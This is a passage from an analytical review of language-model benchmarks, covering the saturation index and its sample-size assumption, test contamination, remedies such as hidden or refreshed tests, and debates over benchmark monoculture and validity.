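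Researchers nevertheless treated both benchmarks as general measures of progress, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The AI Index (2021), an annual report on the field, cautioned that a higher average did not mean systems had surpassed people on every task, and suggested that SuperGLUE might soon need harder tests.

### Sixty benchmarks and a saturation index

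Akhtar and colleagues studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks, including GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD 2.0. They defined a benchmark as saturated when its best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. They calculated a saturation index for each benchmark.

The index compares the gap between the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, with the gap that chance could produce. For a test with *n* questions, the calculation is

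SE = √( [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / √*n* )

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

index = exp(−*R*²).

An index near 1 means the five scores are very close together relative to the estimated uncertainty. The researchers call saturation very low when the index is below 0.01, high from 0.7, and very high from 0.9.

The formula uses √*n* where the ordinary standard error uses *n*. Suppose the best model scores 0.93 on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth best scores 0.92. The formula treats the 10,000 questions as if there were only 100, which gives a standard error of 3.7 points. The one-point gap is then 0.27 standard errors, and the index is about 0.93, or very high. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.37 points and the gap is 2.7 standard errors, which is statistically significant by an ordinary test. The index would then be about 0.001, or very low.

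Akhtar and colleagues reduced the sample size because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest to dominate the results. This is a practical reason, but it does not show that 10,000 questions carry only as much information as 100. Some reduction may be justified because questions about the same passage are not independent, as with SQuAD's 46 test articles, and because leaderboards often combine results from different set-ups. The right amount would vary by benchmark.

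The table gives five of their examples and adds the index that the full sample size would produce.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth | Published index | With full sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
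| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

The order does not change, which agrees with the researchers' own check. The rankings of all 60 benchmarks under the two sample sizes correlated at 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index is therefore reasonable evidence that one benchmark separates the best models less well than another, but poor evidence that a particular benchmark is saturated.

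The categories can be misleading even with the full sample size. On MATH-500, the first and fifth models scored 99.2% and 98.2%, a difference of five questions. That gap is only 1.4 standard errors, so the models are statistically indistinguishable. Both scores are also nearly perfect, so the benchmark fits the definition of saturation. Yet an index of 0.14 would put it in the "low" category. By the usual 95% test, two models are indistinguishable whenever the index is above about 0.02.

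The index also does not distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, although its best models score only about 79%. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) also applies the index to writing tests and finds that scores on most of them cluster well below the maximum, as do scores on two question-answering benchmarks with more ambiguous questions. Majumdar's explanation is that the input does not contain enough information to determine one correct answer, so no model could do much better. This is plausible for a short story, but the index alone cannot rule out a temporary plateau.

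### What went with saturation

Using their main method, Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. The proportion was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when they analysed all the factors together. Developers have had more time both to tune their models to older tests and to build better models, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

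The other consistent predictor was size, with larger test sets less saturated. This is partly a result of the formula, because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap. A larger test can distinguish models more finely, but the correlation is not independent evidence of this.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Several, such as BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), still distinguished between the best models after long use. This may be because experts write harder questions. If so, benchmarks with hard questions from another source might take as long to saturate.

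Hidden test sets made no visible difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show much. Even if keeping a test private halved the risk of saturation from 50% to 25%, at least two of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time. Secrecy makes it harder to raise a score by memorising the answers, but it doesn't stop models that really improve from approaching the ceiling.

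Several of the 60 benchmarks in the sample are also closely related. The sample includes six versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and counts BoolQ both separately and as part of SuperGLUE.

### How researchers detect contamination

A model can also get a top score because its training data contained the test. The most direct check is to search the training data for sequences of words from the test set. OpenAI looked for matching sequences of eight words for GPT-2 and thirteen for GPT-3. Shorter sequences produce false matches from common phrases and quotations, while longer ones miss copies with small changes. Neither length finds paraphrases or translations. The search also requires access to the training data, which most companies keep secret.

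Outsiders can instead test whether a model has memorised the test questions. In a 2024 study that Akhtar and colleagues review, Deng and colleagues removed part of a test question and asked models to fill it in. GPT-4 and Claude filled in the missing parts with unnaturally high accuracy, which suggests that they had memorised the questions. A model that fails this test may still have learned from a question without being able to recite it. Comparing scores on old questions with scores on new ones of the same kind avoids this problem, but requires writing new questions.

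Testing can also cause contamination, because anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet sends the questions to the company that runs it. Akhtar and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark examples.

### Having the passage and having the answer

Overlap between a benchmark and a model's training data does not always reveal the answers. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, a standard part of the training data for language models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported that a search for overlap with GPT-3's training data flagged more than 90% of the examples in SQuAD 2.0. GPT-3's developers inspected some of these by hand and found only the passages in the training data, without the questions and answers. Having seen a passage before is a small advantage, since the model receives it during the test anyway. The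 advantage is much larger if the model has seen the question with its answer, because it can then recall the answer without reading the passage.

That result from 2020 does not show that newer models are free of contamination. SQuAD's hidden test set is less likely to be contaminated than the development set that most researchers now use, because the development set's answers are public.

In language modelling, by contrast, the model is tested on predicting the text itself, so a copy of a *Wall Street Journal* article in the training data would directly lower the model's perplexity on that article. GPT-2's developers found that 0.88% of the eight-word sequences in the Penn Treebank's test set also occurred in their web text, while 2.67% occurred in the treebank's own training set.

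This is reassuring, but the search probably missed some copies. About a third of all eight-word sequences in this version of the treebank contain at least one "unknown" symbol, so they could not match an ordinary copy of the article.

The correct answers in parsing are the trees, so a parser whose network was trained on the plain text of every article in section 23 would have been exposed to the sentences but not the answers. Training on copies of the treebank's annotated files would be a much more serious leak. The licence forbids sharing these files, which reduces the risk but does not remove it. The two checks on GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not cover the trees.

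The distinction is harder to draw for newer tests. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real bugs in public software projects. Akhtar and colleagues note that OpenAI reported that scores on it increasingly reflected whether a model had seen those projects in training. A project can contain both the background material and the answer, because its later versions include the fix. OpenAI also found that some of the automatic tests rejected correct solutions, so a plateau in the scores could come from faulty marking.

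### Remedies and their costs

The oldest remedy is to hide the test answers. SuperGLUE also limited each user to two submissions a day and six a month, which slows down attempts to learn about the test set from scores. Hiding the answers means that somebody has to run a server for as long as the benchmark is in use and, as with SQuAD, that outsiders cannot check the answers for mistakes. Declerck and colleagues found a mistake of this kind in BoolQ, where the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes, even though the accompanying passage calls shower gel a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo.

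Refreshing the questions protects a test against models that trained on earlier questions. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both do this, yet the best models still scored close together on them, with published indices of 0.99 and 0.77. Models can still converge on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, either because they have mastered the task or because they all fail on the same hard part. Organisers also have to keep writing and checking questions, and scores from different editions are not directly comparable. DARPA's air travel tests had the same drawback thirty years earlier.

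Dynabench, which Kiela and colleagues introduced in 2021, collects examples adversarially, by showing people a model's answers and asking them to write examples that it gets wrong. When the model improves, they write new ones. The platform has covered question answering, natural language inference, sentiment and hate speech.

Declerck and colleagues like the approach but list several risks. The examples depend on the model that people were trying to fool, so a different model may score higher on them without being more capable in general. Annotators may concentrate on a few weaknesses, and many examples of a rare case can make it look common. A score on such a test is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model fails in ordinary use. Most Dynabench tasks had no human score in 2023, which made it hard to tell difficult examples from unfair ones.

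Akhtar and colleagues suggest that adversarial and regularly updated tests, such as Dynabench, resist saturation better. However, their 60 benchmarks did not include Dynabench, and the high indices of the two "Live" tests are evidence against this. Their recommendation to use larger test sets and publish confidence intervals is better supported, because both make it easier to see whether a lead is real.

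The last option is to retire a benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that its makers decide in advance when to revise or replace it. GLUE's makers had a successor ready within about a year, but scores on the two benchmarks cannot be compared, so each replacement starts a new series of scores. Choosing new tasks because current systems fail on them also makes later progress look dramatic.

### Do model reports still use SQuAD and GLUE?

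Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Their final list of 60 includes GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD 2.0. They also added benchmarks from highly cited papers and targeted searches, so the list does not prove that recent reports use these three. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models still gave results for SQuAD 2.0. Reports on the strongest models now mostly feature harder tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam and tasks in which a model works as a software agent.

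GLUE and SQuAD remain in use for experiments that do not need a benchmark to separate the best models. In 2026 Fregonara and colleagues used GLUE tasks to study test-set reuse, and Sekharan and colleagues used SQuAD 2.0 to check whether models abstain when they should.

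## How shared benchmarks changed research and publication

Papers in computational linguistics rarely had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but a decade later it was unusual to see a paper without one. Church and Hestness base this account on Church's own experience and do not count papers. Church helped start the Workshop on Very Large Corpora in 1993 as a forum for work based on data, and it grew into a large conference, EMNLP. He later wrote that the founders had only wanted a place for their kind of research, but "now there is no longer much room for anything else".

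Church and Hestness recall that reviewers in computational linguistics used to favour papers from their own school of thought. Reviewers in information retrieval, the study of how to find relevant documents, gave high grades to papers with good results from any school. Computational linguistics gradually adopted this practice, and its reviewers now tend to grade papers more on numbers than on insight. According to Liberman, researchers who had objected to DARPA's twice-yearly tests began to test their own systems every hour.

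The closest available count of what papers contain covers a later period. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025), in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, counted the experimental results in the tables of the 50 most cited papers of each year from 2014 to 2023. The number per paper rose markedly. Three-quarters of recent papers had 100 to 300 results, and the rest had up to 1,000. The paper is an open polemic against such tables, but its count does not show that papers with more numbers offered less insight. A paper that tests a method on all nine GLUE tasks, then again with parts of the method removed, reports more numbers than one with a single score on section 23, but it also provides more evidence. The count may also not reflect typical papers, since it includes only the most cited ones.

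### How few datasets carry most of the use

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues measured how unevenly researchers use datasets. Their data came from Papers With Code, a website that relied on volunteers and automatic searches to record which papers used which datasets. The main analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 broad tasks.

For each task, they calculated the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. It is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. If papers on a task use four datasets 70, 10, 10 and 10 times, the coefficient is 0.60 after a correction for small samples. The median across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

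Koch and colleagues describe this as concentration on "fewer and fewer datasets", but the coefficient can rise without such concentration. Adding four new datasets to the example, each used once, raises it to 0.77, even though the most popular dataset's share falls from 70% to 67%. They found that researchers kept making new datasets that few others used. They also report that the trend largely held with other measures, so these datasets are unlikely to fully explain it.

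Language research was a partial exception. The table gives the median across tasks:

| | All tasks | Computer vision | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers using datasets made for another task | 57.8% | 71.9% | 27.4% |
| Datasets made for the task itself | 62.5% | 53.3% | 76.0% |

The trend toward concentration was also significantly weaker in language research than elsewhere in every statistical model, but whether concentration there rose or fell depended on the model. Koch and colleagues suggest that language communities may be large enough to sustain their own datasets, or that text is easier to collect and label, but they leave the question open. Their figures also combine researchers who borrow a dataset unchanged with those who adapt it, as GLUE's organisers did when they turned SQuAD into QNLI.

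Across all fields, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses that Koch and colleagues could trace to an institution. This is good evidence of who makes the popular benchmarks, but not of harm, since fair comparison depends on shared data. The website also had few papers from before 2015, so the study cannot show how the Penn Treebank's rise affected the variety of research in the 1990s.

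### The argument that benchmarks produced a monoculture

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that a single measure of success sped up progress in AI, allowed deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) to win, and then narrowed the field to that one approach. They drew on 45 interviews, archives, and 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences.

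According to Koch and Peterson, early AI researchers could not agree on what a good theory should explain, so they had no way to settle their disputes. DARPA then began judging systems by their accuracy on unseen data. In 1987 Charles Wayne organised a speech recognition contest between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon and a statistical one from BBN. The statistical system won narrowly that year and beat the rule-based one decisively the next, when five more teams took part. John Makhoul, who helped build the statistical system, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had previously dismissed such models as "dumb engineering".

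For the next 25 years, several families of methods flourished. They were about equally accurate with the computers and datasets of the time. Researchers also valued other qualities, such as simplicity or the ability to learn from few examples. Papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. Tables of final scores have since largely replaced these curves.

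In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its rivals'. Its design was close to that of a 1989 network, but graphics processors allowed its makers to use 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000. Even larger networks then raised scores further. Koch and Peterson argue that when publication depends on record accuracy, the safest choice is to make small improvements to the leading method. Large technology companies had the data and computers to do this, and little reason to try riskier approaches.

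The steps of this argument do not all have the same support:

| Step | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A common measure helped settle disputes | The speech contests, and interviews | How soon the field would have agreed without it |
| Deep learning took off in 2013 | Keyword counts in papers from 1993 to 2018 | Little |
| Other methods lost ground | The same counts, which stayed flat while the field grew | Whether people abandoned them or newcomers chose deep learning |
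| Benchmarks helped cause the narrowing | Interviews, and the order of events | The separate effects of computers, data and company money |

Koch and Peterson write that the other methods "effectively faded away", reasoning that a constant number of papers in a growing field is a shrinking share. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a literature review, repeats the claim without that explanation, so a reader could easily conclude that work on those methods had collapsed, which the counts do not show. The counts treat deep learning as a single approach, although it includes networks as different as the LSTM and those behind BERT.

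The causal claim is the weakest part of Koch and Peterson's argument. By their own account, the field had benchmarks for 25 years without becoming a monoculture, so benchmarks alone were not enough to create one. Deep learning might have become dominant anyway, since it was more accurate at tasks people wanted done. Separating these causes would require comparing AI with a field that had similar computers and data but judged its work differently. The interviews are good evidence that researchers felt pressure to improve the leading method, but they cannot measure how much that pressure changed what people studied.

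*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes a two-way relationship between benchmarks and large networks, which fits the evidence better than a one-way account. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large networks excelled at it. Those networks were also so opaque that it became harder to judge them by anything else.

Koch and Peterson also expect the monoculture to spread to other sciences. *From inference to prediction* (2026) found that deep learning has grown faster than total scientific output since 2015 in all four of the broad domains it studied. Linear and logistic regression, older techniques that researchers often use to estimate how one factor affects another, stagnated or fell behind. Deep learning is therefore spreading, but these figures do not show whether other sciences are also adopting benchmarks as their main way of judging research.

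### What researchers gained

The strongest argument for benchmarks is that an unfashionable approach can win, as one did in the 1987 contest. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher, makes the same point about ImageNet in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a set of interviews. He recalls that deep learning carried a stigma, and that minds began to change only after a striking result on a benchmark people understood. If he is right, deep learning first got a fair hearing through the same system that later favoured it. Kyunghyun Cho, another interviewee, was less impressed and thought evaluation could be much better if researchers did not "lazily maximize the number of publications".

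Benchmarks also made claims easier to check. When Church was preparing a paper on part-of-speech tagging in 1988, people told him that the field had already solved tagging and the rest of syntax, and that he should work on something harder. He and Hestness blame funding proposals, which each had to promise more than the last, so researchers declared the old problems solved and moved on. Church was nervous about presenting his tagger, but the audience welcomed a program that worked and could withstand a credible test. Seven years later, Magerman's parser scored only about 84 on a shared test, which showed that syntax had not been solved.

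A third benefit, harder to foresee, was that rankings mostly held on new data, as in the SQuAD replication, even though researchers had freely reused test sets. Hardt writes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did."

Another example is BLEU, a score that compares a program's translation with several human ones. Developers began to tune their translation programs automatically to raise this score, and the tuning worked remarkably well, though Church and Hestness would have expected it to find bad translations that happened to score well.

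### What rankings left out

Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis argue that rankings become less informative when publication depends on them. If a paper must beat earlier results to appear, every published paper will do so, and readers learn very little from a new record. The history of language modelling supports this worry. Several designs had set records on the Penn Treebank, but their advantage over the older LSTM disappeared when Melis and his co-authors tuned them all equally.

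Researchers may also have less reason to find out why a method works. Church warned in 2017 that the literature was turning into "a giant leaderboard", with better numbers and less insight. But in parsing, Gildea and Bikel published findings on word-pair statistics without setting a record. The pressure to win did not prevent all such work, although nobody has measured how much it discouraged.

Cost is a more complicated objection. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis estimate that training one large model costs about as much as the annual research budget of an American university in the top 15%, and about a hundred times the median budget. A small group cannot compete at that level, but it can still take part in the field at lower cost by adapting somebody else's model or analysing its errors.

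Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis also object that most benchmarks serve only a tiny share of the world's peoples. The Penn Treebank, SQuAD and GLUE are all in English. A researcher who moves abroad to join a leading laboratory may spend a career improving English scores while programs for their own language fall further behind. They do not measure how often this happens, but researchers clearly have an incentive to work on English.

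Whoever makes a popular benchmark influences which problems others work on. In face recognition, companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the sole funders of four of the eight most used datasets. The makers of one, MS-Celeb-1M, later withdrew it after a controversy over privacy. Koch and colleagues suspect that funders shape the field's research agenda by funding popular datasets, but say that testing this was beyond their study.

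### What a score can support

A fair ranking does not establish what a high score means. Church and Hestness recommended borrowing the concept of validity from psychology, where researchers routinely ask whether a test measures what they think it does. They knew of few examples in their own field. One was the original BLEU paper, which compared BLEU scores with human ratings.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* develops this into a method. It treats validity as a property of the conclusion that somebody draws from a score, and not of the benchmark itself. The researcher states the conclusion, lists the conditions under which it would follow, gathers evidence for and against each one, and then narrows the conclusion to fit. The table applies its five kinds of conclusion to a SQuAD system with an F1 of 95:

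| Kind | Conclusion about the system | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | It would score about 95 on more questions of the same kind | Enough independent questions, which did not influence the system |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other question-answering datasets | Stable results across texts and measures |
| Conceptualization | It is that good at reading comprehension | Questions, passages and a score that represent the skill |
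| Predictability | No system could do much better | Varied systems, enough data, and all the relevant information |
| Decision | A company should use it to answer customers | Real benefit, fairness between groups, and no wider harm |

Results on new Wikipedia questions largely supported the first conclusion, but those on Amazon reviews contradicted the second, at least for the score itself. Alibaba's claim that machines had surpassed humans in reading comprehension was an example of the third. Jia and Liang's earlier tests, which added misleading sentences to passages, had already given good reason to doubt it.

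ImageNet has undergone more of these checks than most benchmarks. In one experiment, 16 models ranked in almost the same order on other image tasks as on ImageNet. In another, six learning methods that had brought gains on ImageNet brought similar gains on a new dataset. But even small changes to the data changed error rates sharply.

ImageNet's scoring also has odd effects. A system may give five labels for a picture, and it gets full marks if any one is correct. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" get full marks. A system that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets nothing, even if the dog is on a street where all five are plausible. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* concludes that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better much more strongly than claims about how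 good they are.

The fourth kind of conclusion is about the limits of prediction. In a 2017 contest, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how 15-year-olds and their families were faring, using a survey of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.03 for whether a parent had lost a job. Life may be that unpredictable, but the survey may also have been too small or have missed important facts. The same doubt applies to any benchmark where scores have levelled off below the maximum.

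AI companies often draw broader conclusions. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examined the benchmarks that model builders highlight. Many were presented as measuring general knowledge or reasoning but mostly tested science and mathematics. The paper calls such benchmarks "flexible narrative devices" that serve marketing more than science. The mismatch between the broad claims and the narrow questions is easier to check than this interpretation of motives.

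A valid benchmark can still add little. In *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science*, Spelda and Stritecky (2026) discuss AI models that help with research, whose development depends partly on the benchmarks people choose for them. They recommend benchmarks on which a model's score is hard to predict from its existing scores. If twenty benchmarks all rank models in the same order, another that does the same gives developers no reason to try anything different.

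### Whether ideas should count for more than rank

In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) proposes a larger change, that reviewers judge a paper mainly by its idea about how a system works. The idea must predict a "signature", a pattern researchers can look for in a modern model, and the experiment should be designed to find it.

One of his examples is mixup, which trains a network on blends of two training examples. A blend might be 70% one picture and 30% another, with the label divided in the same proportions. The idea is that this makes the network behave more smoothly between examples. If so, its output should change roughly in proportion as one picture is blended into the other. Researchers can check this directly, and a small network may be enough to begin with. A higher score alone would not show whether the idea was right, because some other change in the training could have caused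 it.

Diaz-Rodriguez argues that the present system gives papers a "complexity premium" because reviewers take large models and elaborate experiments as signs of depth. He advises reviewers not to reject a paper mainly because it sets no record, and to ask whether any result could contradict its idea. He would keep benchmarks as tools for testing ideas. Jia and Liang's experiment is a good example, since it used SQuAD's own passages and score to test a prediction about word matching.

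It is difficult to decide which ideas deserve attention. Church and Hestness remember when reviewers relied on their own judgement, and a good benchmark score was valuable because a hostile reviewer could not easily dismiss it. Requiring researchers to make a prediction that could fail gives some protection against a return to that kind of reviewing. Reviewers would still have to judge whether a confirmed prediction matters, and researchers from different schools could still disagree about that, as they did before 1990.
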